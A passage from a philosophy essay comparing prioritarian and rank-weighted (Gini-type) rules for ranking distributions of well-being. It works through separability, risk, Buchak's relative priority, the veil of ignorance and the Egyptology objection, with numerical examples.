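Only prioritarian rules therefore combine the strong transfer principle with separability, continuity, anonymity and Pareto. Rank-weighted rules with falling weights meet all these conditions except separability, so anyone who prefers one of them to every prioritarian rule has to explain what is wrong with separability. Critics of additive rules object that enough small gains can outweigh one person's large loss.

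### Leximin and the choice of scale

The theorem doesn't apply to leximin, because leximin isn't continuous. Suppose Ann has 4 under both of two options, while Bob has 10 under the first and 5 under the second. Leximin ranks the first option higher, because Ann ties and Bob is better off. But if we lower Ann's level in the first option by any amount, however small, leximin ranks the second option higher. As Broome notes, no function that assigns each distribution a single number can represent this ranking. He still counts leximin as prioritarian, because he defines the view by separability and the transfer principle without requiring continuity.

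The discontinuity comes with extreme priority for the worst off. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Darsh and a group of other people all have a serious chronic illness. Darsh also gets occasional headaches, so he is slightly worse off than the rest. A pill can either stop his headaches from becoming slightly more severe or cure everyone else of the illness. Leximin favours helping Darsh, even if the group has thousands of people.

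Dropping continuity doesn't always have such extreme results. The encyclopedia describes a rule that compares sums using one concave function and breaks ties by comparing sums using another. This rule is separable and not continuous, but a large enough group of better-off people can still outweigh one worse-off person. According to the encyclopedia, the attractions of such rules still need investigation.

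In 1978 the economists Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers found that, given a certain assumption about measurement, leximin is almost the only separable alternative to utilitarianism (reported in Sakamoto 2021, *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion*). Suppose that a ranking satisfies anonymity, Pareto, separability and a weak equity condition, which excludes rules that always side with better-off people. Suppose also that the ranking stays the same if we add the same amount to everyone's well-being number or multiply everyone's number by the same positive amount. This last assumption, called cardinal full comparability, treats well-being like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where the zero and the size of the unit are conventions. The ranking must then be either leximin or roughly utilitarian. A roughly utilitarian rule could, for example, rank by total well-being and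 use leximin to break ties.

Concave functions fail this test of measurement. Under the square-root rule, subtracting 4 from everyone's number can reverse the ranking of options A and B. Some functions, such as g(w) = −e^(−w), avoid this reversal because adding a constant to every level multiplies every term by the same factor. But changing the unit can still reverse the ranking. On the original numbers, option B scores −0.007 and option A −0.018, so B is better. If we divide all the levels by ten, B scores −1.056 and A −1.038, so A is better.

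Sakamoto regards the theorem as a kind of impossibility result, because utilitarianism ignores how well-being is distributed and leximin ignores its total amount. He thinks the reasonable response is to abandon separability. Rank-weighted rules pass both tests of measurement, so their defenders have an argument unrelated to history.

A prioritarian can reply that changing the scale should also change the formula. Sakamoto himself illustrates this with money. Suppose we have a concave rule for incomes in dollars and want to apply it in yen, at 100 yen to the dollar. We multiply each yen figure by 0.01 and then use the old function. The rule ranks actual incomes as before, and it is still concave. Similarly, a prioritarian can say that her function applies to lives, whatever numbers we use to label them. She then has to say which life counts as zero, if her function needs one, and how large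 a unit is.

### Valuing equality and separability together

Fleurbaey (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, argues that a person can value both equality and separability, even though inequality is a relation between people and caring about it may seem to require rejecting separability. Some egalitarians and prioritarians may therefore rank distributions the same way for different reasons.

The equally distributed equivalent is the level that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. Under the square-root rule, we find it by averaging the square roots and squaring the result. For Ann and Bob alone, it is 6.66 under option A, where the average is 7, and 6.41 under option B, where the average is 6.5. An egalitarian can treat the shortfall from the average, 0.34 under A and 0.09 under B, as the loss due to inequality. She counts B's greater equality in its favor, but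 judges that it doesn't make up for the lower average.

If we add Cleo at 20, the averages rise to 11.33 under A and 11 under B. Subtracting 1.02 and 0.89 for inequality gives equivalents of 10.31 and 10.11. Adding Cleo increases inequality in both options, but A is still better. The egalitarian considers inequality at every stage, but she ranks these options, and any others, exactly as a square-root prioritarian does.

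Broome makes a related point about Parfit's levelling-down objection. Parfit argued that if inequality is bad in itself, making better-off people worse off must be an improvement in one respect, even when it helps nobody. He thought prioritarianism avoids this problem. Broome replies with a rule that multiplies the levels of each pair of people and adds the products. As long as everyone's level is positive, the rule satisfies the transfer principle, and making someone worse off never raises any of the products.

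This rule isn't separable, though. Suppose option B gives Bob 8.5 units instead of 8. If Cleo has 1, B scores higher, by 56 to 54, but if she has 20, A scores higher, by 320 to 312.5. So a rule can avoid the levelling-down problem as well as a prioritarian one does without being separable. Broome concludes that the levelling-down objection doesn't support prioritarianism, and thinks the best argument for prioritarianism comes from the theory of risk.

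### The argument from risk

The economist John Harsanyi published the theorem behind this argument in 1955. It concerns prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Broome states three assumptions. The first is that the goodness of prospects for each person follows expected utility theory, so we can assign numbers to outcomes and rank prospects by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. The second is that the overall goodness of prospects follows the same theory. The third, usually called ex ante Pareto, is that two prospects are equally good overall if they are equally good for everyone, and that one is better overall if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody.

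None of them mentions unaffected people, but together they imply separability. Suppose that Ann will have either 4 or 10, and Cleo either 0 or 20, depending on a coin flip. In one prospect, Ann gets 4 when Cleo gets 0, and 10 when Cleo gets 20. In the other, Ann gets 4 when Cleo gets 20, and 10 when Cleo gets 0. Each of them has the same chances either way, so the prospects are equally good for both and therefore equally good overall. If v is the overall value of an outcome, with Ann's level first, then

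v(4, 0) + v(10, 20) = v(4, 20) + v(10, 0)

and so

v(10, 20) − v(4, 20) = v(10, 0) − v(4, 0)

Raising Ann from 4 to 10 adds the same value whether Cleo has 20 or 0. This holds at any other levels, so overall value must be a sum with one term for each person.

Economists have proved the theorem in many forms, including one by Deschamps and Gevers (1979) that Broome lists. *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber 2023) derives sums across both people and possible states of the world from weaker conditions. Given some other axioms, its main requirement is statewise dominance, under which a prospect is better if its outcome is better in every state.

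The theorem gives prioritarians separability, but it also threatens their concave function. In Harsanyi's sum, the same curve determines both how bad inequality is and how bad risk is for each person. Many writers assume that a prospect is exactly as good for someone as her expected well-being, which Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis. Each person's term is then linear in her well-being, and the sum is utilitarian. A prioritarian who accepts the hypothesis therefore has to give up one of Harsanyi's assumptions. Ng (2000), in *From separability to unweighted sum*, also arrives at utilitarianism, but does so by calling the case for separability compelling and adding an individualistic axiom.

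### Ann's coin flip

Suppose Ann can have 4 units of well-being for certain or flip a coin for 10 or 0. The flip gives her an expected 5 units. Cleo is the only other person, and her well-being is the same whatever happens.

Ex post prioritarians sum the square roots of people's well-being in each outcome, then average over the outcomes. Ex ante prioritarians first work out each person's expected well-being, then sum the square roots. The third method, from Fleurbaey's *Assessing risky social situations*, ranks prospects by their expected equally distributed equivalent.

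| Method | Cleo has 0: flip | Cleo has 0: sure 4 | Cleo has 100: flip | Cleo has 100: sure 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post prioritarian | 1.58 | **2.00** | 11.58 | **12.00** |
| Ex ante prioritarian | **2.24** | 2.00 | **12.24** | 12.00 |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent | **1.25** | 1.00 | 34.16 | **36.00** |

All three methods agree with the square-root rule when there is no risk, but under Fleurbaey's, Cleo's level decides whether Ann should flip the coin. When Cleo has 0, the equivalent is a quarter of Ann's level, so the flip is worth 2.5 or nothing, an average of 1.25, against 1 for the sure thing. When Cleo has 100, the flip gives an equivalent of 43.3 or 25, an average of about 34.2, against 36 for the sure thing. The flip is better if Cleo has less than about 1.4, and the sure thing is better if she has more. Without risk, Cleo's level can change the gap between two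 options' equivalents but not which is higher. It can change the choice under risk because the size of the gaps matters when we average over outcomes.

A prioritarian who adopts this criterion is therefore open to the Egyptology objection.

Fleurbaey and Zuber give an example in which Robinson Crusoe is deciding whether to climb a tree while Friday is on the other side of the island. They use the version of the criterion that depends only on the level of the worst-off person in each outcome. Suppose that Robinson has 5 if he stays on the ground, and an even chance of 2 or 10 if he climbs. If Friday has 20, Robinson is always the worst off, and climbing raises the expected lowest level from 5 to 6. If Friday has 6, climbing lowers it from 5 to 4, because Friday would be the worst off, at 6, in Robinson's good outcome. The criterion then implies that Robinson shouldn't climb, even though his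 choice doesn't affect Friday.

Fleurbaey's criterion follows from two plausible conditions. The first is statewise dominance, which lets us replace each possible outcome with an equally good one in which everyone has the same level of well-being. The second is that if people are certain to end up equal, the prospect with higher expected well-being is better. Each of the other two methods violates one of these conditions. The ex post method violates the second, because it ranks the sure 4 above the flip even if everyone gets the same outcome as Ann, when the flip gives them all a higher expected level.

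The ex ante method violates dominance. Suppose a coin flip will leave either Carlie with 80 and Dave with 20, or the reverse. The alternative is 49 each for certain. However the coin lands, 49 each is better by the square-root rule, because the square roots sum to 14, compared with 13.4 for the unequal outcome. But the flip gives both people an expected level of 50, so the ex ante method ranks the flip higher.

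### How much separability can survive

Even some defenders of separability shouldn't want all of it under risk. Suppose that two people each have an even chance of getting 0 or 1. Fleurbaey and Zuber think an egalitarian will prefer that both always get the same amount, rather than that one gets 1 and the other 0. These prospects can differ only in what the first person gets in each state, which leaves the second person unaffected. Full separability would then require us to ignore the second person, so we couldn't consider whether the two outcomes match. Fleurbaey and Zuber therefore require a rule to ignore only unaffected people who bear no risk.

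They prove that, under Fleurbaey's two conditions and a few standard ones, this requirement leaves only two possibilities. One is to rank prospects by expected average well-being, which is utilitarian. The other is a family of rules that multiply people's levels of well-being together, sometimes after rescaling them. For two people, the simplest of these rules ranks prospects by the expected square root of the product of their levels. Cleo's level then multiplies the value of both Ann's options by the same factor, so it can't change how the options rank. These rules can be strongly averse to inequality, but only if well-being stays within a limited range, and greater aversion requires a narrower range.

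The multiplicative rules also depend on the number of unaffected people. Suppose Ann chooses between a sure 4 and an even chance of 1 or 10. If Cleo is the only other person, the rule compares square roots, and the gamble ranks higher, at 2.08 to 2.00. If there are two other people, it compares cube roots, and the sure thing ranks higher, at 1.587 to 1.577. The rule therefore avoids the objection about the Egyptians' levels but is still open to the one about their numbers.

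Fleurbaey and colleagues asked whether a richer description of outcomes would help. They let the evaluation of a person's final situation depend on what could have happened to her as well as what did, since what could have happened may bear on whether she was treated fairly. They kept dominance, applied the Pareto principle only to final situations, and again required the ranking to ignore the levels of unaffected people who bear no risk. With some further conditions, including a limited requirement to ignore such people's existence, they proved that prospects must be ranked by a sum over people and states of the world.

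That sum leads to a dilemma. When everyone will be equally well off whatever happens, it seems right to rank prospects by how good they are for each person. But a person's term in the sum depends only on her own prospect, so if it measures how good that prospect is for her when everyone is equal, it must also do so when people are unequal. The rule then takes no account of the inequality that results once the coin has landed. Fleurbaey and colleagues conclude that giving priority to the worst off in every state conflicts with even minimal respect for people's prospects, and that only relaxing separability eases the conflict.

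### How prioritarians reply

Ex post prioritarians keep separability and reject ex ante Pareto. Fleurbaey has given a partial justification for rejecting it. People who take a risk don't know how they will end up, but an observer may know that some of them are bound to lose. Protecting everyone from the risk is then in the interest of the future losers, even if they would all accept the risk beforehand.

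This doesn't help with Ann's coin flip, where nobody is bound to lose. The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argue that weighing a person's possible gain against her own possible loss is different from weighing one person's gain against another's loss, because only the second raises a question of fairness. Ex post prioritarians treat the two alike, so they may turn down a gamble that is better for Ann and affects no one else. Broome thinks such objections are incomplete until the critic says which of Harsanyi's assumptions is false.

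Another reply is to reject Bernoulli's hypothesis. Perhaps risk is itself bad for Ann, so her own prospects should be ranked by the expected square root of her well-being. The sure 4 is then better for her than the flip, by 2 to 1.58, and the ex post method no longer goes against her interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if the same function is used for individual risk and for priority, the ex post method satisfies expected utility theory, dominance, ex ante Pareto and full separability under risk.

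I think this is the most promising reply in formal terms, but it has a price.

The badness of inequality and the badness of risk now have to match exactly. Broome finds this surprising, because fairness is relevant to inequality but not to risk. The prioritarian also needs a way of measuring well-being that doesn't rely on choices between gambles. If expected utility measures well-being, Ann's square roots are her levels of well-being, and the rule that adds them up is utilitarian.

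McCarthy presses this difficulty in *The Priority View* by comparing two ways to measure well-being, judging directly which differences between lives are larger and judging which gambles over lives are better. He sees no guarantee that the two measures agree, and cites empirical evidence that they differ for the strength of people's preferences. The same ranking could then be prioritarian on one measure and utilitarian on the other. McCarthy therefore doubts that anyone can simply intuit the truth of the transfer principle, which presupposes a unit of well-being.

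Some prioritarians, including Nils Holtug, avoid ranking prospects. On their view, called factualism, one choice is better than another if it will in fact lead to a better outcome. If Ann flips the coin and wins, flipping was better than taking the sure 4, and if she loses, it was worse. Cleo's level makes no difference either way, because the ranking of outcomes is separable. Ann still has to decide before the coin lands, and factualists leave that decision to a separate procedure, which they would choose for how well it tends to work.

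## The case for weighting people by rank

Economists who work on rank-weighted rules have replaced separability with a weaker condition. Philosophers have tried to explain why a person's rank among others should affect how much her well-being counts.

### Separability within a fixed order

In *Measurement of inequality*, Ebert (1988) proposed ordered independence as an axiom, calling it separability in rank-ordered subspaces. A rank-ordered subspace is a set of distributions that put people in the same order. Within each such set, the axiom makes an unaffected person's level irrelevant.

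This axiom leads to the family that Weymark introduced if we also assume anonymity, the Pareto principle, continuity, the strong transfer principle and cardinal full comparability (the assumption that the zero and unit of the well-being scale are conventions).

Suppose the three people have 4, 10 and 20, and the worst-off person suffers a small loss. Say the middle person would have to gain five-thirds of that loss to make up for it. Ordered independence implies that this ratio would be the same if the best-off person had 15 or 50, because she would still be at the top.

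Now double everyone's number and add 1, so that the first two levels become 9 and 21. If the zero and the unit are conventions, the ranking cannot change, and the gain must still be five-thirds of the loss. With a different multiplier and a different constant, we can turn 4 and 10 into any other pair of unequal levels. The rate of exchange between the bottom place and the middle place is therefore five-thirds at every level. (The best-off person's number changes too, but her level is irrelevant as long as she stays at the top.)

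The same argument gives a fixed rate between the middle place and the top. If a unit in the middle is worth three at the top, and a unit at the bottom is worth five-thirds of a unit in the middle, then a unit at the bottom is worth five at the top, and the weights are 5, 3 and 1. The weights belong to places rather than particular people because of anonymity, and they fall from the bottom to the top because of the strong transfer principle.

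Falling weights always violate full separability, as the example of Cleo showed. So someone who accepts this view of measurement and wants a continuous rule that satisfies the strong transfer principle must give up separability, though she can keep ordered independence. Sakamoto's *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being* (2020) explores what else becomes possible without separability, including a generalised form of leximin.

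Ordered independence doesn't favour rank weights by itself, because prioritarian rules satisfy it too. Without the assumption about measurement, it allows a separate function for each place:

W = g₁(w₍₁₎) + g₂(w₍₂₎) + … + gₙ(w₍ₙ₎)

A prioritarian uses the same concave function for every place, while a defender of rank weights uses straight lines whose slopes fall from the worst-off place to the best-off. *Measurement of inequality* uses the axiom to characterise the generalized Ginis jointly with the Atkinson and Kolm-Pollak families, which correspond to prioritarian rules with particular concave functions. The choice between ranks and a concave function therefore depends on the claim about measurement, which prioritarians reject, or on a moral reason to think that rank matters.

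### Moral value and moral weight

Buchak offers such a reason in *Relative Priority*. She starts from three claims that prioritarians accept. The first is that how good Ann's life is for her depends only on what her own life is like, including any effects other people have on it. The second is that of two distributions with the same total, the less spread-out one is better. The third is that inequality is not bad in itself, because only facts about individuals have intrinsic value.

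Buchak thinks relative position can still determine how much each person's good counts towards the overall good, even though these claims seem to leave no room for it. One of her analogies is a long jump competition in which a jumper's score is two-thirds of his best distance plus one-third of his second best. If he jumps 7.9, 7.6 and 7.0 metres, he scores 7.8. If his last jump had been 8.2 metres, he would have scored 8.1, and the 7.6-metre jump would not have counted. The judges care only about distance, but how much each jump counts depends on how long the others are.

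Similarly, Buchak thinks that how well off Bob is doesn't affect how good Ann's level is for her, but that her level counts for more in the overall good if he is better off than she is. Suppose Ann goes from 100 to 110. For a prioritarian, a gain of this size has less moral value the higher Ann's level is, and everyone's moral value has the same weight. For Buchak, the gain has a moral value of 10, the same as its value to Ann, and its weight depends on her rank. With weights of 5, 3 and 1, it adds 50 to the weighted sum if she is the worst off of three people, 30 if she is in the middle and 10 if she is the best off.

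The distinction between value and weight gives Buchak her own reason to reject separability. Egalitarians who think inequality is bad in itself can say that Cleo's level matters because it affects how unequal each option is. Buchak says it matters because it helps determine Ann's and Bob's places in the ranking, and so how much their well-being counts. Some philosophers define egalitarianism as the rejection of separability, which would make Buchak an egalitarian even though she doesn't treat inequality itself as bad.

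Both reasons can support the same ranking of distributions, since any rank-weighted average equals the ordinary average minus a penalty for inequality. Buchak replies that the reasons behind a ranking still matter, because they face different objections. The levelling-down objection, for example, may be a problem for people who value equality in itself. But Buchak can say that a loss to Bob that benefits nobody makes things worse and in no way better.

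The philosopher Iwao Hirose had already defended the same formula. As Buchak reports, his 2009 article *Reconsidering the Value of Equality* treats inequality as a feature of how we combine people's well-being, instead of one of the things we combine. On this view, relations between people determine how much priority each person gets. Hirose endorsed the formula in his 2015 book *Egalitarianism*, where he classifies it as egalitarian and asks whether it or prioritarianism has the more acceptable implications. Buchak agrees with much of this, but thinks Hirose gives no positive reason for caring about relative position in this way.

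Her own reason is that the goodness of a society has a closer conceptual link to how its worse-off members fare than to how its better-off members fare. The analogies make this claim easier to understand but give it little support. A chain is only as strong as its weakest link because of how chains break, and athletic prowess plausibly depends on what an athlete can do at his best. In these cases, we know something about the whole that explains the weights. Utilitarians and prioritarians deny that we know anything similar about societies.

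They might also object that giving Bob's interests less weight than Ann's treats him as less important. Buchak answers that equal treatment requires only anonymity. If Ann and Bob traded places, Bob's interests would get the extra weight.

### Three objections to prioritarianism

Buchak argues for rank weights partly on the grounds that they avoid three problems prioritarians face. All three arise because prioritarians distinguish how good something is for a person from its moral value.

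The first concerns a world where Ann is the only person. Suppose a prioritarian assigns moral values of 100, 190 and 250 to well-being levels of 100, 200 and 300. Going from 100 to 200 benefits Ann as much as going from 200 to 300, so she has equally strong reasons to want each. But the first improvement has a moral value of 90 and the second only 60. A stranger who cares only about Ann would therefore have stronger reasons to help her with the first. Buchak finds this hard to accept, since nobody else's interests are at stake.

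Under risk, the difference can also lead ex post prioritarians to choose against Ann's interests, as in the earlier coin flip. Ex ante and factualist prioritarians avoid that conflict, but Buchak thinks they still have to explain why a gain's moral value should differ from its value to Ann when she is alone.

Andrew Williams proposes a restricted prioritarianism. When a choice affects only one person, we maximise her expected well-being, and we apply the concave function only when several people's interests are involved. Buchak objects that this makes the theory less simple. *Prioritarianism: A (Pluralist) Defence* (2019) agrees that one-person and many-person choices differ morally, but explains the difference by the value of autonomy, which is relevant only when we choose on behalf of one person. A prioritarian who also values autonomy can then defer to Ann about risks to her own life.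 This answers cases about gambles well, but it is less clear that it answers Buchak's case without risk, because Ann would welcome both improvements and the puzzle is about how strong a stranger's reasons are.

A more direct reply is that the first improvement matters more. If someone is always hungry, giving her a daily sandwich seems more urgent than helping her once she has enough to eat. Buchak warns that the sandwich also benefits a hungry person more. To test the intuition, we have to imagine a later change that would benefit her just as much, such as curing a minor ailment and drastically raising her pay. When Buchak imagines a change that large, she no longer thinks the sandwich has greater moral value, though prioritarians may not share her reaction.

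Rank weights are guaranteed to avoid the one-person problem only when Ann is alone. Suppose she can have 4 for certain or flip a coin for 10 or 0, and Cleo has 5 whatever happens. With a weight of 3 for the worse off and 1 for the better off, the sure thing scores 17. The flip scores 25 if Ann wins and 5 if she loses, an average of 15. Averaging the scores favours the sure thing, although the flip gives Ann a higher expected level and doesn't affect Cleo. A defender of rank weights can avoid this result by applying the weights to people's expected levels, but that method also has problems, as Nebel's cases will show.

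Buchak's second objection is that we may be unable to distinguish the priority function from the well-being scale. Suppose we think it is better for Ann and Bob both to have moderately happy lives than for one to have a very happy life and the other an unhappy one. A prioritarian might put the unhappy, moderate and very happy lives at 0, 49 and 100 and add square roots, which gives 14 for the equal distribution and 10 for the unequal one. A utilitarian might put the same lives at 0, 7 and 10 and add these numbers, again getting 14 and 10. They agree about every distribution of these lives. To show that utilitarianism gives too little priority to the worse off, a prioritarian needs a way to measure well-being that doesn't depend on our judgements about distributions.

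Rank weights are easier to separate from the well-being scale than a concave priority function is. We can infer the relative sizes of benefits from trades that leave everyone's rank unchanged, and the weights from trades between people at different ranks. But this method assumes, as Buchak does, that moral value equals well-being. If there were also a concave priority function, we could infer only its combination with the well-being scale, not each separately. Utilitarians make the same assumption when they infer well-being from a ranking of distributions, so defenders of rank weights are no worse off on this point.

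The third objection is that many prioritarian functions, including the square root, require a meaningful zero. Buchak doubts that there is one, and thinks it would be hard to locate if there were. We also seem able to judge many distributions without knowing where the zero lies, which suggests to her that our judgements don't depend on it.

Buchak cites a reply by Adler to the second and third objections. Adler derives a measure of well-being from preferences among lotteries over whole lives, and assigns zero to never existing. This gives prioritarians a scale that doesn't depend on judgements about distributions, and a fixed point on it. But they have to accept Adler's particular way of comparing existence with non-existence, and accept that facts about risk are needed to understand fairness even when nothing is uncertain.

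The corresponding disadvantage of rank weights is that they ignore absolute levels. If everyone gains 1,000 units, the relative weights on Ann's and Bob's well-being stay the same, even if the change takes them from misery to splendid lives. For people who find this unacceptable, Buchak suggests a hybrid view that applies a concave function to each person's level and then weights the results by rank. This restores concern for absolute levels, but it again requires separating the concave function from the well-being scale and, for many such functions, setting a zero point on that scale.

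### Choosing for a stranger

Buchak also has an argument that doesn't rely on a conceptual link between a society's goodness and its worse-off members. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), Buchak asks, as Harsanyi and John Rawls had, how people would choose between distributions if they didn't know which person they would be. Harsanyi thought choosers should assume an equal chance of being each person and maximise expected well-being, which leads to average utilitarianism. Rawls denied that they could assign probabilities and thought they should follow maximin, the rule of making the worst position as good as possible.

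Buchak accepts Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances but rejects his theory of rational choice. On her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, people may reasonably give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. In her example, someone can keep a dull job worth 4 or join a start-up with a 20% chance of giving her 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. The start-up's expected value is 4.01, slightly more than the dull job's. A cautious person might instead divide the benefits into layers and weight each layer by the square of her chance of getting it.

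| Layer of benefit | Size | Chance of getting it | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| From 1 to 4 | 3 | 80% | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| From 4 to 6 | 2 | 30% | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| From 6 to 7 | 1 | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The start-up is now worth about 3.10, so she keeps the dull job. If we read the percentages as shares of a population, we can use the same table to evaluate a policy that leaves 20% of people at 1, 50% at 4, and so on. Someone who might be any of these people and squares her chances this way would prefer a policy that gives everyone 4. Squaring produces the Gini rule because it gives each layer the same weight as that rule does.

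People have different attitudes to risk, so Buchak needs to say which attitude the choosers should have. In her example, an acquaintance has shoulder pain that is equally likely to come from a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle agonising, while ice would help a pulled muscle a little and do nothing for a spasm. He might reasonably choose heat for himself. But if we don't know his attitude to risk, Buchak thinks we should choose ice for him, even if we know that most people would take the gamble. More generally, she thinks that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Behind the veil, this leads to weights that favour the worse off without ignoring everyone else.

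Buchak's view would also explain some survey evidence. In a 1993 study of health care by the economist Eric Nord, respondents gave the interests of the worst off roughly five times the weight of the interests of the best off, but most were much less cautious about risks to themselves. On Buchak's view, individuals may choose any reasonable attitude to risk for themselves, while social choices should use the most cautious of these attitudes.

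The argument supports rank weights in general, not the Gini rule in particular, because she doesn't say exactly how cautious a reasonable person can be. It also depends on her theory of rational choice. If people behind the veil should instead maximise expected well-being, the argument supports utilitarianism.

### When the effects of a policy are uncertain

Buchak applies the veil only to distributions without further uncertainty. Nebel asks what the veil implies when we don't know how a policy will turn out. Suppose Cat and Dan both have the attitude to risk that matches the Gini rule, so they give the worse of two equally likely outcomes three times the weight of the better one. They face four policies whose results depend on a coin flip.

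| Policy | Heads: Cat, Dan | Tails: Cat, Dan | Gini value if heads | Gini value if tails | Value to Cat | Value to Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 32 | 32 | 38 | 26 |
| Q | 32, 28 | 60, 32 | 29 | 39 | 39 | 29 |
| R | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 26 | 38 | 32 | 32 |
| S | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |

Each value in the last four columns is three-quarters of the lower of two numbers plus a quarter of the higher. Under P, for example, Cat gets 32 or 56, so P is worth 24 + 14 = 38 to her.

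Behind the veil, there are four equally likely possibilities, because the chooser might be Cat or Dan and the coin might land either way. From best to worst, they have weights of 1, 3, 5 and 7, which add up to 16. The four levels under P are 56, 32, 32 and 24, so its value is

(56 + 3 × 32 + 5 × 32 + 7 × 24) / 16 = 30

R has the same four levels, so it is also worth 30. S has two levels of 52 and two of 24, which makes it worth 31.

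If P, R and S are the only policies available, the chooser behind the veil therefore picks S. But P would produce a better distribution than S whichever way the coin lands, by 32 to 31, and both Cat and Dan would rationally prefer R to S, also by 32 to 31. The chooser still picks S because she considers only a list of levels and ignores which levels would occur together and which belong to the same person.

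Without the veil, we could apply the weights in two steps, but either order also leads to trouble. If we first find the Gini value of each outcome and then apply the cautious attitude to the coin flip, P beats Q by 32 to 31.5. Yet Q is better for both people on any plausible attitude to risk, because it gives each of them at least as good a chance of reaching every level. If we first find the value of a policy to each person and then apply the Gini weights, R beats Q by 32 to 31.5, although Q produces a better distribution however the coin lands.

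Nebel proves that every rule that violates separability faces a conflict of this kind. The Gini rule's verdicts on Ann, Bob and Cleo illustrate why. In one lottery, heads leads to option A with Cleo at 20, and tails leads to option B with Cleo at 0. In the other, heads leads to B with Cleo at 20, and tails leads to A with Cleo at 0. By the Gini rule, the first lottery produces a better outcome whichever way the coin lands. But in both lotteries Ann has an even chance of 4 or 5, Bob of 10 or 8, and Cleo of 20 or 0. So a defender of the Gini rule has to either prefer the first lottery although it isn't better for anyone, or deny that it is better although it is sure to turn out better.

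Rejecting one of these principles may be reasonable, and prioritarians often have to. But the veil violates both, and Nebel thinks this is especially awkward for Buchak. Under her theory of rational choice, individuals should never pick a gamble that is sure to turn out worse, and she defends the veil by saying that policies must be justifiable to each person. He concludes that his cases cast doubt on her argument for rank weights but don't refute the weights themselves. Buchak could use the veil only to rank distributions and choose a two-step method for risk. She would then violate only one principle, but she would have to explain why we should trust the veil about distributions and not about policies with uncertain effects.

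### Do the choosers know their chances?

Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, criticises a different part of the argument, the assumption that choosers have an equal chance of being each person. He considers this assumption as applied to Rawls's question of how a society's basic institutions should distribute goods such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. To compare average utilitarianism with a rank-weighted rule, the choosers would need probabilities to weight, so they would have to know what social classes each principle would produce and how many people would belong to each.

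Weithman doubts that anyone could know this. The classes that would exist under average utilitarianism depend on what wages it would take to fill necessary jobs, how people trade off work against leisure, and even how much they envy one another.

Buchak had responded to a similar worry in a 2023 article, *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*. She imagined discovering that a certain kind of society always has 60% of its people in the upper class and 20% in each of two other classes. Knowing this wouldn't tempt choosers to favour themselves, so she saw no reason to hide it from them. Weithman answers that the veil should do more than ensure impartiality. Any such regularity would hold only under particular cultural, economic and technological conditions, which might be unjust. If the choosers take those conditions as given, he argues, their principles can't be a basis for criticising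 those conditions.

Buchak could reply that the choosers don't have to predict anything if they rank distributions directly. The description of a distribution includes the share of people at each level, which supplies the probabilities. The resulting ranking would not depend on facts about any particular society. This would save the argument as an account of which distributions are better, but it wouldn't tell Rawls's choosers which institutions to adopt. Weithman limits his conclusion to basic institutions and leaves open whether Buchak's approach suits narrower questions, such as how to distribute scarce medical resources.

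### Whose good?

In *Relative Priority*, Buchak considers a version of Parfit's "divided world" example, though she doesn't discuss the Egyptians. Cecil lives apart from Ann and Bob, and neither side knows that the other exists. Ann and Bob can have either 125 and 200 or 100 and 300. With weights of 5, 3 and 1, from worst off to best off, the first option is better if Cecil has 150, by 1,275 to 1,250, and the second is better if he has 0, by 600 to 575. The example raises the question of how Cecil's level could matter to this choice.

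Buchak replies that overall good is always the good of some particular set of people. For the group consisting of Ann and Bob, Cecil is irrelevant, and the second option is better, by 600 to 575. For the group of all three, his level matters, but she sees nothing strange in this because he belongs to the group. The drawback of her view, she says, is that we have to decide whose good to promote. She leaves open which group that is, but it could be the people whose interests are at stake, our present society, everyone alive now or in the future, or humanity as a whole.

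This doesn't answer the Egyptology objection. If the relevant group is everyone who ever lives, it includes the Egyptians, and how well off they were can determine whether Ann or Bob should get help. Hirose's idea that inequality is a feature of how we combine people's well-being also leaves open which people to include. The veil of ignorance raises the same question about who the chooser might be. On the Population Reference Bureau's figures, a chooser who might be anyone born so far has about a 93% chance of being one of the dead.

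Buchak's best reply is probably to separate judgements about history from decisions about what to do. Parfit's remark was about whether research in Egyptology could be relevant to a decision. Buchak can agree that it isn't, because our decisions should aim at the good of a smaller group. She can add that the rest of history is less surprising as a consideration when the question is which option makes human history as a whole better.

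She already has some reason to use a smaller group. In arguing that we don't need a meaningful zero, she cites the philosopher Larry Temkin's observation that the plight of poor people in the United States moves us because of how they fare relative to others in their society, since they are very well off by historical standards. This supports rank weights only if people are ranked within their own society. In a ranking of everyone who has ever lived, poor Americans would be high up, and their interests would get little weight.

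However, if the ranking of whole histories doesn't guide our decisions, a defender of this reply needs a separate principle for selecting the group whose ranking does. Anonymity can't provide one, because it treats all people alike. Including only the people whom a choice affects would make the Egyptians irrelevant, but Buchak's 2017 paper distinguishes her view from a rival on this point. On the rival view, the strength of a person's claim depends on how she compares with others whom the choice might affect, while on Buchak's it depends on how she compares with others in society.

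A bolder defender could accept that the Egyptians matter even to decisions, by analogy with individual choice. Suppose one person faces three equally likely outcomes, one of which is the same whichever gamble she takes. If she weights the outcomes 5, 3 and 1 from worst to best, the level of the fixed outcome can change which gamble she prefers, just as Cleo's level can change the ranking of A and B. Expected utility theory forbids this, but Buchak argues that it can be rational. Anyone who agrees already accepts that something a choice cannot change may still be relevant to it. But the analogy is weakest against the strongest part of the Egyptology objection, because all three outcomes are possible futures for one person, which gives her an obvious reason to consider them together. Nobody faces the prospect of being Ann, Bob or an ancient Egyptian.

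## Rank weights when the number of people can change

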